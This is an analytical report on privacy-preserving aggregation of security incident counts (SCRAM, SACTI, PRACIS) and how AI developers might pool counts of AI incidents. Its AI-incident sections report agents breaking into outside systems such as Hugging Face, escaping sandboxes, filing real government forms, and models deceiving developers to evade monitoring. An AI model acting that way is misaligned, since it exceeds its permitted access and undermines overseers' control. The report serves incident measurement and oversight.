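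SCRAM can only add, but Reynolds and colleagues used addition to produce several kinds of statistics. To find an average, they divided a total by the number of firms. To find how losses were distributed, they set up five cost bands, and each firm entered the number of its incidents in each band. Adding these entries gave a rough histogram without revealing the cost of any particular incident. They used the same method to count how many firms had chosen each step of the scale for each control.

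The questionnaire also divided each incident's loss equally among the controls the firm blamed for it. If a firm blamed three controls for a $300,000 incident, each was assigned $100,000. This is crude, since one of the three may have mattered far more than the others, but it gives every control a dollar amount that SCRAM can add up. The round produced 161 totals. AI developers could copy this design by recording which safeguards failed in each incident and totaling the failures for each safeguard.

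To deal with formatting errors, SCRAM began verifying a checksum before accepting a firm's file. A checksum can detect a damaged file, but not a wrong loss figure entered by a firm. Reynolds and colleagues accept some imprecision to keep the inputs private.

A firm can combine the published totals with its own private figures to estimate its risk:

annual risk = P × L × G

The totals give P, the average number of incidents per firm per year, and L, the average loss per incident. G, which Reynolds and colleagues call the Defense Gap Index, depends on how a firm's defences compare with the group's average. A firm with average defences has a G of 1, and one with weaker defences has a higher G. Each firm works out its own G in private, so it can learn that its defences are below average without anyone else finding out.

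*Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters*, a lecture by another of SCRAM's designers (Weitzner, 2024), gives figures for municipalities. P is 0.016 and L is $157,688, so a municipality with average security should expect to lose about $2,500 a year. If its security is 30% below average, G is 4.75 and the expected loss is about $12,000; at 10% above average, G is 0.59 and the expected loss is about $1,500.

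These estimates are less precise than they look. The lecture draws on a SCRAM survey of 84 municipalities, with results as of June 2022. If the 1.6% annual incident rate comes from those 84 municipalities, it amounts to only one or two incidents a year, so a single costly attack could greatly change the average loss.

The survey also found something similar to the 2020 result about ports. Patching, or installing security updates, scored 84 out of 100 for adoption, yet it was in the highest category for losses. Checking the security team's work was in the same loss category but scored only 23 for adoption. The result for checking suggests an obvious remedy, which is to start doing it. The patching result is harder to act on because most municipalities already believed they were patching.

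### Following a query through the MISP framework

Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues wanted to eliminate SCRAM's manual data entry, so their framework takes its figures directly from the MISP databases in which organisations already record threats. As long as the members use the same malware names, nobody has to fill in a separate spreadsheet.

Suppose an analyst at a bank wants to know how many intrusions of each malware type the whole network recorded in August. The query goes through five steps:

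1. The analyst logs in and chooses which events to count. An identity-management program confirms that the analyst has permission.
2. The analyst's software notifies the bank's own computing service, which contacts the matching services at the other organisations.
3. Each service fetches the relevant events from its local MISP database and encrypts its figures under the collective public key.
4. The services combine the encrypted figures, then jointly re-encrypt the totals under the analyst's own key.
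5. The analyst's software decrypts the totals and displays them as a chart. The analyst can also add them to the bank's own MISP database.

Each event record stays with the organisation that logged it, and only the analyst can read the totals. An organisation outside the network can also ask for totals if the members authorise it.

The published chart of malware counts used synthetic data, so it shows that the query works from start to finish but does not measure actual malware. Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues found that encryption added negligible time compared with waiting for the databases to respond. This is expected because each database does most of the computation before encryption starts, and the encrypted part is just a short sum. The researchers also note that MISP's standard interface works well for fetching fewer than about 10,000 events, and that larger queries need a direct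 copy of the database. An AI developer is unlikely to have 10,000 incident reports in a quarter.

### Training shared models on encrypted data

The framework can also train a shared statistical model without any member revealing its data. This takes much more computation than counting, because the members must repeatedly exchange encrypted results as the model improves.

In the first test, Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues trained a model to predict the threat level, from 1 to 4, that an analyst had assigned to an event. They used about a million entries from the public MISP database run by CIRCL, the Luxembourg response centre. The model was right 96% of the time, and encryption did not change its accuracy.

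But the model relied mostly on administrative details, such as whether an analyst had finished the write-up and whether the entry had gone out to other organisations. A second version, which prepared the data differently, relied most on the week and month of the event. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction should not count as an assessment of the incident's risk. They suggest filling MISP automatically from security systems, so that a model could learn from facts about the intrusion itself. A model trained on AI incident reports could easily go wrong in the same way, for instance by learning to treat a report's length as a sign of the incident's severity.

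The second test used public recordings of network traffic to train a model to recognise denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a system with requests. Eight simulated organisations each held an equal share of the recordings. When data was scarce, the shared model was clearly more accurate than the models each organisation trained alone, and almost as accurate as one trained on all the data in one place. The advantage disappeared once each organisation had plenty of data.

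This result is encouraging for rare events, since a single AI developer may have only a few serious incidents to learn from. But eight equal parts of one dataset resemble each other much more than the records of eight real organisations would. Organisations use different equipment, attract different attackers and record things differently, so a shared model may do worse for them than it did in the test.

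Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues also tested a common alternative to pooling, generating synthetic examples to make up for a shortage of attack data. On real test data, a model trained on real data was wrong about 0.5% of the time, and one trained partly on synthetic attacks was wrong about 1% of the time. Both did better on synthetic test data than on real data, so a researcher who used synthetic data throughout would have overestimated how well the model worked.

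To measure the cost of training, they ran ten simulated organisations on one server:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Peak memory | 13 GB, mostly for creating the keys |
| Data sent per organisation in each training step | 0.26 to 31.4 MB, depending on the settings |
| Total time, with a simulated network delay of 10 milliseconds | Less than ten times as long as training without encryption |

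Training time grew in proportion to the amount of data. The slowdown from encryption shrank as network delay grew, because both versions then spent more time waiting for messages. A quarterly count needs only one sum and one joint decryption, so it avoids the repeated training steps. The members still have to create keys, but they can do this once, when they set up the network, and store them.

### SACTI and the rule about zeros

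TNO, a Dutch research organisation, built SACTI (Secure Aggregation of Cyber Threat Intelligence) with EU funding. A central computer, the aggregator, sends members a list of known threats. The members use secret sharing to add up how often they have seen each one, and the aggregator publishes the totals on MISP.

MISP's *SACTI* (2022) explains that organisations are reluctant to reveal their sightings partly because hackers could use them to work out which attacks an organisation fails to detect. A total usually hides each member's sightings, but not always. If the news has reported that one member suffered a ransomware attack, and no other member has sightings of that ransomware, the total is that member's own figure.

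SACTI therefore withholds a total count unless enough members have a count above zero. The obvious way to enforce this is for each member to declare, in secret-shared form, whether its count is positive. The members add up the declarations and reveal the total count only if the number of positive counts reaches an agreed minimum.

But a curious member could cheat. Suppose the minimum is three and only two members have seen the threat. A third member, whose count is zero, claims it is positive. The group then reveals the total, which is still correct, so nobody notices the false claim.

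Veugen, Spini and Muller (2025), in *Secure aggregation of sufficiently many private inputs*, describe how SACTI prevents this by deriving the declaration from the count itself. Each member writes its count in binary, using seven digits, which allows counts up to 127. It then counts the ones in that number and writes the answer in binary, and does the same again with the result. A count of 5 goes through these stages:

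- 5 in binary is 0000101, which contains two ones.
- 2 in binary is 010, which contains one one.
- 1 in binary is 01.

The last number always fits in two binary digits, z₁ and z₀, and both are zero only if the original count was zero. So the formula

n = 1 − (1 − z₀)(1 − z₁)

gives 1 for a positive count and 0 for a count of zero. In the example, z₀ is 1 and z₁ is 0, so n = 1 − 0 × 1 = 1.

The repeated counting saves time. The members could test all seven original digits directly, but they would have to multiply seven secret numbers together, and most of those multiplications would need an extra exchange of messages. After the two rounds of counting, they need only one multiplication.

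The members secret-share every digit at every stage, then check them jointly without revealing them. Each digit b must satisfy b(1 − b) = 0, which is true only for 0 and 1. Each stage must also correctly count the ones in the stage before. To save messages, SACTI multiplies the results of these checks by random weights and adds them up, so only two sums need testing. It generates the weights after the members have sent their digits, which stops a cheater from choosing errors that cancel out. If the checks succeed, the members always reveal how many counts were positive, but they reveal the total only if enough were.

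A member can still cheat by reporting a false count, such as 1 instead of 0. The member passes every check, helps the group reach the minimum, and can subtract the false count from the total afterwards. SACTI only ensures that such cheating makes the total wrong, whereas a false declaration in the simpler scheme would have left no trace.

SACTI also protects less against collusion than the methods that keep a member's count secret even if all the other members collude. It assumes that most members are honest. With its standard setting, any two of four AI developers could combine their pieces and read the other two's counts. In a community of a hundred organisations, fifty would have to collude, so the design suits a large threat-sharing community much better than a small group of competitors.

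Veugen and colleagues ran all the members as separate processes on one computer with a six-core processor, using random counts. SACTI computed about 200 totals a second with three members and about three totals a second with 20 members. The time per total increased about 70-fold, more than the roughly 44-fold increase they would have expected from theory. They attribute the difference mainly to the limits of the computer.

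By extending the curve, the paper estimates that 100 members could compute 10,000 totals in about 11 hours, but its tests had at most 20 members and no real network delays. Speed would not be a problem for AI developers, because even at three totals a second, a list of 20 incident categories would take about seven seconds.

### PRACIS and the untrusted broker

*PRACIS* (2017), by de Fuentes, González-Manzano and colleagues, is designed for organisations that trust one another and want to read one another's reports, but do not trust the *broker*, the server that forwards each report to the members who have subscribed to that type of incident. A cloud company might run the broker, or an attacker might have broken into it.

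The reports use STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format for describing cyber threats. PRACIS encrypts the three fields that would reveal most about the incident: the type of system affected, the effect, and the sender's confidence in the report. It uses format-preserving encryption, which turns one valid entry into another. For example, a confidence level of "low" might become "unknown". The broker's existing software can therefore handle the encrypted report like any other. Subscribers with the right key can recover the original.

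PRACIS puts the counts in a field that normally holds the report's identification number. The sender fills this field with a row of counters, one for each incident type. It sets the counter for the reported type to 1 and the rest to 0, then encrypts the whole row with Paillier encryption. The broker adds the encrypted rows and sends the result to a designated reader, who can decrypt it. If two members report malicious code and a third reports improper use of a system, the reader sees a 2 in the counter for malicious code and a 1 in the counter for improper use.

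Each row also contains a random-looking number that the reader has assigned to the sender. In de Fuentes and colleagues' example, the three numbers are 49, 20 and 21, so the reader expects them to add up to 90. If they don't, the broker has lost or altered something. To make this check, the reader needs to know how many reports each sender made, which the broker supplies along with the encrypted sum.

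The reader therefore knows how many incidents each member had and how many there were of each type, but not which member had which type. De Fuentes and colleagues argue that the reader would have little chance of guessing the full breakdown, because even two members and nine incident types can produce tens of thousands of possibilities. But their calculation treats all the possibilities as equally likely, and a reader often already knows something about the members. The reader may also care about only one member and one type of incident, and so not need to guess the rest.

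PRACIS in its current form would suit AI developers badly because they don't want to disclose their incidents to one another. They could use only the counting part and have a regulator read the counts, but the broker would still see when each developer sent a report. A developer that suddenly sent five reports in a day would reveal that something had gone wrong. Sending one encrypted list every quarter avoids this.

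The prototype could prepare nearly 700 reports a minute, while the average organisation had 81 incidents a minute, according to a survey that de Fuentes and colleagues cite. The broker could add 10,000 encrypted rows in 2.1 seconds. The tests ran on a single machine with 1 GB of memory and did not involve real organisations. The prototype used 1,024-bit Paillier keys, which are shorter than current security standards allow, so a modern version would be slower, but it would still be far faster than a few AI developers would need.

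### Evidence of regular use

SCRAM has the strongest record of use, with at least three rounds involving real organisations. But the participants and the questions changed each time. The 2020 companies reported on nearly 200 security measures, and the 25 firms reported on 22. The rounds therefore can't be compared to see whether any kind of failure was becoming more common, which is one of the main things AI developers would want to learn from quarterly totals.

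SACTI's source code is freely available and works with MISP, but the 2022 announcement warned that SACTI's key management system was suitable only for research and for simulations on one machine. As of May 2026, the code page, COSSAS's *SACTI*, listed no releases, and its example still used three simulated members with random counts. De Fuentes and colleagues also published their code as a proof of concept.

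The MISP framework was closer to becoming a product. In 2022, Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues wrote that it was undergoing tests in healthcare, banking and finance, including pilots with hospitals. This account comes from the team that built the framework. The pilots are also limited evidence that hospitals would reveal how often attackers had broken in, because a hospital willing to analyse patient records with the same software may not be willing to share that information.

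Organisations outside cybersecurity have used related methods on confidential data for years. Reynolds and colleagues list auctions in Denmark, the linking of private datasets in Estonia, a system that lets banks match inventories without revealing them, and a study that estimated the gender wage gap from private wage data. The wage study is probably the closest parallel to an incident count, because pay figures, like incident figures, can embarrass the organisation that supplies them.

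In the SCRAM rounds, an MIT team developed the platform, worked with participants or their industry body to collect the data, and interpreted the totals. AI developers would need someone to do the same work every quarter, starting with a questionnaire that they would all answer in the same way.

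## Turning unlike reports into comparable counts

Encrypted addition combines count vectors position by position. If the seventh number counts break-ins in one developer's vector and customers' fraud attempts in another's, the computer still adds them, but the total is meaningless. The MISP framework avoids this problem because its members take malware names from a common list.

AI developers have no common list of incident types. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, July 2025) found no consensus on what an AI "incident" was. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, October 2026) reported that there were no standards for AI incidents, and that transparency efforts would be unreliable until somebody developed them. Healthcare has had similar trouble. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in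 2024 that voluntary reporting there had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

### What the existing definitions count

California's SB 53 requires developers of very large models to report any *critical safety incident* to the state within 15 days. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds:

- Somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) without permission, and this results in death or injury.
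- Harm results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not apply if a test was designed to elicit the deception.

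Only the deception clause can apply when nobody has suffered harm. The law does not require developers to report near-misses. It covers models that a company uses only internally, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its deception clause closely matches California's, based on the description in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But the Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A developer may therefore have to classify an incident before it knows what happened.

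The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report *serious incidents* "without undue delay". These are events that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice adds detail. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that near-misses appear three times in the code and nowhere in the Act. Under the code, a developer may have to reassess its risks after a near-miss, but it does not have to file a report. Developers that signed the code may therefore already keep records of near-misses that nobody outside the company sees.

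The October guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), has the broadest government definition of an agent's own failures. It covers control incidents during development, testing and use, including events unrelated to hacking, such as unauthorised payments. It excludes actions that an attacker prompted, so the agencies regard an agent that follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page as instructed. The agencies also tell each developer to set its own severity scores, and they leave a common scoring system to future work.

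Weeks later, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report with a wider scope that includes attacks on AI systems and misuse by people. (Both documents call advanced AI "super intelligence", or SI.) Two developers who follow different NIST documents could therefore end up with different logs.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, uses other categories. Its *FMF Information Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement under which members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". A trick for bypassing a model's safeguards is a vulnerability, a group trying to steal a model is a threat, and a model's ability to help build a biological weapon is a capability of concern. These categories suit warnings, but members can't use them to count incidents because they describe dangers rather than events.

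Two other schemes classify public reports. The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025 with 29 criteria, including the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. Under the framework, an event is an incident if it led to harm and a hazard if it plausibly could have. The AI Incident Database accepts reports of alleged harms and near-harms, and its editors can classify each entry under several taxonomies. One, from CSET, describes the harm, while another describes the system's goal, its technology and the likely technical failure. Counts by harm can't be added to counts by technical failure, even when both cover the same incidents.

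| Definition | Trigger | Severity threshold | Near-misses | Testing and internal use | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Misuse or theft of weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control, deception of the developer | Death or injury, catastrophic harm, or materially increased catastrophic risk | No | Yes, except deception that a test was designed to elicit | Below the threshold, according to officials |
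| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Close to California's | Close to California's | No | Close to California's | Probably below |
| EU AI Act and code | Harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | "Serious", which the Act does not define precisely | Only in the code, for reviewing risks | Unclear | OpenAI notified the EU |
| US guidance (voluntary) | Uninstructed actions that compromise limits or oversight | "Significant" | Yes, as a separate category | Yes | Control incident |
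| Frontier Model Forum | A vulnerability, threat or capability of concern | No common figure | No separate category | Not specified | Fits no single category |
| OECD framework | Harm linked to an AI system | Actual harm | Yes, as hazards | Includes development | Probably an incident |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near-harm | None fixed | Yes | If publicly known | Listed as an incident |

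### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

The breach is a good test because its main facts are public. There are no known deaths or injuries, so California's deception clause is the closest fit. The agents broke OpenAI's rules, but the clause requires deception of the developer and a materially increased catastrophic risk. California officials said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

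A developer counting critical safety incidents would therefore be right to enter 0 for this event, and one counting control incidents would be right to enter 1.

In New York, whether the breach counts depends on the version of the RAISE Act. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an earlier version, which covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, including a model acting "other than at the request of a user". The breach might well have qualified under that version. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that lawmakers amended the Act before it took effect. The breach would probably not qualify under the new wording.

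OpenAI notified the EU of the breach. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The notification doesn't settle whether the breach was reportable, since a company may report a doubtful case to be safe. Under the code of practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

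OpenAI's other incidents are harder to classify. Its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it as a discussion forum. Hennis wrote that OpenAI had reported this to the EU, but Euractiv later said in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that it had not. OpenAI also had not filed a report about RubyGems, a software registry that its agents targeted in May. Independent researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

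Regulators may eventually clarify the EU's threshold. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins, but lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

### Agreeing on a list

Developers don't need to settle these legal arguments to produce a useful total. They can record the facts of each incident and leave the legal thresholds out of the count. A short list might have six categories:

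1. An agent entered an outside organisation's system without permission.
2. An agent took some other uninstructed action that affected an outsider.
3. An agent broke its operator's limits, but no outsider was affected.
4. An agent came close to one of these outcomes, but a safeguard or luck prevented it.
5. A person used a model to cause harm.
6. Something else happened, or the facts are in dispute.

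The Hugging Face breach goes in category 1, whatever a regulator decides. The RubyGems incident might go in category 6 until someone establishes what the agents did. A reader who wants an approximate count of control incidents can add the first three totals. The developers could add a separate position for incidents that caused death or injury, to help readers interested in California's threshold.

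Separating the list from the law also protects comparisons over time. If developers counted only what the law required, a change in the law could look like a change in AI behaviour. Both state and federal changes have been proposed. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would override the incident-reporting rules of California, New York and Illinois.

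The list needs a rule for events that fit more than one category. For example, an agent may break its operator's limits to enter an outside system, which could fit categories 1 and 3. The simplest rule is to assign each event to the first category that fits. The developers could instead count an event in every category that applies, but then adding the categories together would count some events twice.

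They might also want to know whether incidents happened during testing, internal use or customer use. Splitting six categories by these three stages gives 18 positions, which still fit easily into one ciphertext. But each extra distinction gives coders another chance to disagree and spreads a small number of incidents over more categories.

### Translating each developer's records

Each developer then maps its internal labels to the common list. Some labels will match a category exactly, and the developer can merge narrower ones. Labels broader than a common category are difficult, because somebody has to reread the reports and divide them up.

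Outsiders know little about these internal systems. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) found no published serious-incident framework from Google DeepMind, while OpenAI described response plans with specific protocols for AI safety incidents. Developers could show one another their translations without revealing any counts, though even the names of internal categories might be sensitive.

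Developers must sort incidents into the shared categories before encrypting the counts. If a developer encrypts a count of 2 that combines a break-in with a milder escape, the computer that adds the counts can't put one in category 1 and the other in category 3, because only the original reports describe each incident.

Before using the translation on real reports, the developers should test it on fictional ones. Every developer classifies the same cases and shows its answers to the others, which is safe because the cases contain no secrets. The cases should include awkward ones:

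- an agent follows instructions hidden in a web page
- an agent reaches the open internet but does nothing there
- an agent tries fifty times to enter a system and never succeeds
- two developers' models work together in one product, and one of them sends an unauthorised payment

When the answers differ, the developers need to find out why. A definition may need rewriting, or one company's translation may be wrong. They should then test the revised rules on new cases, because coders may remember their answers to the old ones.

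The developers should also check that everyone is using the same version of the list. They could reserve the last two positions and have everyone enter 1 and then 0. With four developers, the totals there should be 4 and 0. If one developer's numbers have all shifted down a row, at least one of these totals will usually be wrong, although nobody will know whose file caused it. This check catches layout errors, but not reports put in the wrong category.

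### The same events in three different logs

Suppose the same three things happen at each of developers A, B and C in one quarter. An agent tries 12 times to enter an outside company's system and succeeds once. A faulty network setting lets four agents reach the internet, where they do nothing. And an agent that should be filling in practice forms submits 20 real ones to a government website.

Developer A opens one ticket per underlying problem, and labels both the break-in and the internet access "sandbox escape". B opens one record for every successful break-in, every agent that reaches the internet and every submitted form. C's security system records every attempt, but the forms are in a separate product-quality log that the incident team doesn't check.

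| Developer | Break-in | Website forms | Internet access | Untranslated vector | Translated vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 "sandbox escape" | 1 ticket | 1 "sandbox escape" | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| B | 1 record | 20 records | 4 records | (1, 20, 4) | (1, 1, 1) |
| C | 12 alerts | Not in this log | 4 alerts | (12, 0, 4) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Total | | | | (15, 21, 8) | (3, 3, 3) |

Without translation, website forms look like the most common problem, with 21 incidents, but 20 of those came from B. Break-ins look five times as common as they were. The encryption worked correctly in both cases.

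Each company needs a different correction. A has to reopen its "sandbox escape" tickets and separate them. B has to merge records that share a cause. C has to merge its alerts and search another team's log. Translating labels would not have revealed the need for that search.

### Choosing a counting unit

In the example, everything that follows from one failure and affects the same outside organisation counts as one event. Under this rule, Anthropic's July disclosure counts as three events, because Claude entered three organisations in separate incidents. The 20 visa applications that a model filed with the State Department count as one, assuming the same failure caused them all.

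It would be better to count events in the main category and attempts in a separate position. A group might reasonably count attempts because they show how persistent an agent was, but software can repeat an action thousands of times. If attempts went in the main category, one agent stuck in a loop could account for most of the industry's total.

The rule also has to cover failures shared by several companies. A single mistake in one of Irregular's test networks could lead to break-ins by models from different developers. Each developer would count its own break-in, so the total would measure the number of break-ins, not the number of separate mistakes that caused them.

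Duplicate reports can also distort the counts, since an evaluator, the model's developer and the company that built a product with it might all record the same event. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife in which air traffic employees supplied 7% of the reports in a US government database and added information to another 7% that had already come from other sources. The people maintaining that database could recognise duplicates by reading the reports, but an encrypted sum counts each duplicate as another incident.

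One solution is for only the developer whose model acted to count an event. If several models were involved, the developers could assign the event to whoever made the model that chose the harmful action. This requires knowing whose model that was, which is not always easy. GovAI recommends making the attribution of agents' actions more reliable.

### Denominators and search effort

A rise from 10 incidents to 20 is worrying if developers ran the same number of agents, but encouraging if they ran ten times as many. The totals therefore need a denominator, such as the number of tests or the hours agents worked. Developers might consider these figures more sensitive than their incident counts, since the figures reveal how much computing a company is doing, but developers can include them in the encrypted vector too.

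The choice of denominator can greatly change an incident rate. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about 2 per 100,000. After the wider search, the count was four incidents and roughly 481 million transcripts, or fewer than 1 per 100 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because the wider search covered a far larger and more varied set of records.

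Test runs are a reasonable denominator for break-ins during tests, but runs can last minutes or days. Agent-hours account for the difference in length, although an hour with internet access is more dangerous than an hour without. The best denominator for break-ins may be agent-hours with access to tools that could reach an outside system. Developers would then have to agree on what counts as access.

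The large numbers can also produce a wrong total. With t at 65,537, a total of 141,006 runs wraps round twice and comes out as 9,932. The developers can avoid this by choosing a larger t or by entering runs in thousands.

Even with a good denominator, a developer can have a low rate because it isn't looking for incidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the US reporting systems. A comparable estimate for AI would be hard to make, because a bird often leaves a mark on the aircraft, while two of the organisations that Claude entered had not noticed it until Anthropic told them. Matias and Zhang add that companies can't observe many incidents involving models that users have downloaded, and that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators.

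A developer could estimate how many incidents it misses by planting fictional ones in its own logs. If its monitoring finds 40 of 50 planted incidents, its detection rate is 80%, so if it finds 8 real incidents, about 10 probably occurred. This works only if the planted incidents are about as hard to find as the real ones, so the estimated detection rate will probably be too high for new kinds of failure.

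It would also help if developers reported how many transcripts they searched and how each incident was found. If outsiders find fewer incidents while developers find more, monitoring may have improved. If developers reported only a total, the same change could look as though the models were behaving worse.

### Measuring agreement between coders

Even under the same rules, two people may classify a report differently. Suppose two coders read the same 100 reports and decide whether an agent entered an outside system. Both say yes for 12 reports and no for 72. They disagree on the other 16, with each coder saying yes to 8.

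They agree on 84% of the reports, which sounds good. But each coder says yes 20% of the time, so they would agree on 68% even if they chose at random (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. These coders are halfway between.

They would both still report 20 break-ins, because their disagreements cancel out. A consistent bias distorts totals more than random disagreement does. If one developer always puts doubtful break-ins in the near-miss category, its break-in count will be too low every quarter. The fictional cases should therefore measure which way each developer tends to err, as well as how often.

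Measured agreement rates for AI incident databases are scarce, so developers can't assume that an existing taxonomy is reliable enough. They would have to measure agreement on their own list. Rates from public news reports might not apply to internal reports, which contain more detail that can resolve some disagreements but also create new ones.

AI models could do much of the coding, which would help if developers had thousands of near-misses. But if each company used its own model, that model might be assessing failures by a closely related one. The group could instead choose one model that every developer can download and run internally with the same instructions. This would keep reports inside each company and make the coding more consistent.

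But consistent coding can still be wrong. If the shared model doesn't detect a new type of deception, every developer will miss it. People should check a sample of its decisions, including reports it labelled harmless. When the group replaces the model, it should run both versions on the same reports for a quarter, to see how much of any change in the totals comes from the new model.

### Finding a wrong code after encryption

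Suppose the correct totals for a quarter are 18 break-ins and 15 near-misses, but one developer has categorized five break-ins as near-misses. The published totals are then 13 and 20, which both look plausible and still add up to 33.

As with the wrongly formatted file in SCRAM, nobody outside the company can open the records to spot the mistake. Checks like SACTI's don't catch it either, because 5 is a valid number in both positions.

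The checking therefore has to happen inside each company, before encryption. A second coder could classify the reports without seeing the first coder's answers. An outside auditor could visit, read the reports under a confidentiality agreement, and compare them with the vector. If there are only a few dozen reports, the auditor could read all of them. Developers should keep a private record linking each report to its category, so they can trace an error found later.

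Developers will certainly need to make corrections. An investigation can change a company's understanding of an incident months later, as happened with Anthropic's July findings, and SB 53 allows developers to file amended reports. With encrypted totals, a developer can send a correction of +5 break-ins and −5 near-misses. The scheme has no negative numbers, so the developer enters −5 as 65,532 when t is 65,537. Adding this to the 20 published near-misses gives 65,552, which wraps round to the correct total of 15.

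The group should combine corrections and publish them on a fixed date. If it updated the totals after each correction, readers could compare the old and new totals and see, for example, that someone had just found five misfiled break-ins.

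## What a total gives away when there are few developers

Encryption can't prevent people from working backwards from published figures to an individual developer's count, for example by comparing an old total with a corrected one. This seldom matters with hundreds of contributors, but with about five it is the main technical obstacle to a shared count of AI incidents.

### Working backwards from 13

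Suppose five developers had these numbers of break-ins in one quarter, and published only the total:

| A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 13 |

There are 2,380 ways to divide 13 break-ins among five companies, and an outsider who knows only the total cannot rule any of them out. C can subtract its own seven and learn that the other four had six between them, which leaves 84 possibilities. It also learns that it had the most, since none of the others can have had more than six.

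In the earlier example with three developers, the other two could pool their counts and subtract them from the total to get C's count of seven. Statistical offices have long faced this problem because they publish totals for industries with only a few companies. *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* by Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025), treats such a coalition as rather theoretical, but adds that a financial adviser who worked for most of the companies could do the same subtraction alone. The AI equivalent might be a testing company like Irregular, which could know about most of a quarter's break-ins without anyone colluding.

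Public disclosures narrow the possibilities further. If A and D have already announced their four and two, anyone can work out that B, C and E had seven between them. (This assumes the announcements were complete, which Anthropic's in July was not.)

Readers can also work out a new member's count from a change in the total. If a sixth developer, F, joins and the group recalculates last quarter's total to include it, a rise from 13 to 16 tells every reader that F had three incidents. F should therefore start with the next quarter, when the other counts will have changed too. Even then, a large jump in a usually stable total would give readers a rough idea of F's count.

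A total of zero reveals that every developer's count is zero. Clark, Garfinkel and Claffy, in *Differential Privacy, Firm-level Data and the Binomial Pathology*, give the example of 100 firms that each report the share of their computers with the latest security patch. An average of 50% reveals little about any one firm, because many combinations produce it. An average of 0% is possible only if every firm has patched nothing. They call this the *binomial pathology*, and it also occurs at 100%. A total of zero break-ins is good news and probably harmless to reveal, but it would be embarrassing to reveal that zero developers had searched their old transcripts.

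### The attack on SCRAM's outputs

Publishing several statistics about the same companies reveals more about them than publishing any one alone. In *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis supervised by three SCRAM researchers, Magrefty demonstrated this with a *linear program*, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value a quantity can take, given a set of equations and limits.

An attacker treats each firm's private figures as unknowns. Each published total gives an equation, and some limits are obvious, such as that losses can't be negative. Solving for the highest and lowest possible values of one unknown gives a range that must contain the true figure. If the two values are the same, the attacker knows the exact figure. Magrefty found that SCRAM's totals revealed sensitive information about individual participants in this way. The encryption worked as intended, but it didn't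 cover what the results might disclose about a firm's identity, defences or losses.

A toy example shows how quickly the ranges can shrink. Suppose the five developers publish a histogram along with the total of 13. It shows that two developers had no break-ins, two had between one and five, and one had six or more. A knows that it had four, so the other developer in the middle band and the one in the top band had nine between them. The developer in the middle band had at least one, so the top developer had six, seven or eight.

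If D has publicly disclosed its two, A can infer that the remaining seven all belong to one developer out of B, C and E, since the other two had none. If A then saw a news report of just one break-in by C's model, A could conclude that C had all seven.

Magrefty proposed new privacy guarantees for SCRAM, drawing on two existing definitions. One is *predicate singling out*, which Cohen and Nissim developed in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (2019) to give a precise meaning to "singling out", a term from EU data protection law. A predicate is a description that a record either fits or doesn't. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a Dutch-speaking vegan concert pianist born on 15 March. An attacker succeeds by using the published results to find a description that fits exactly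 one record.

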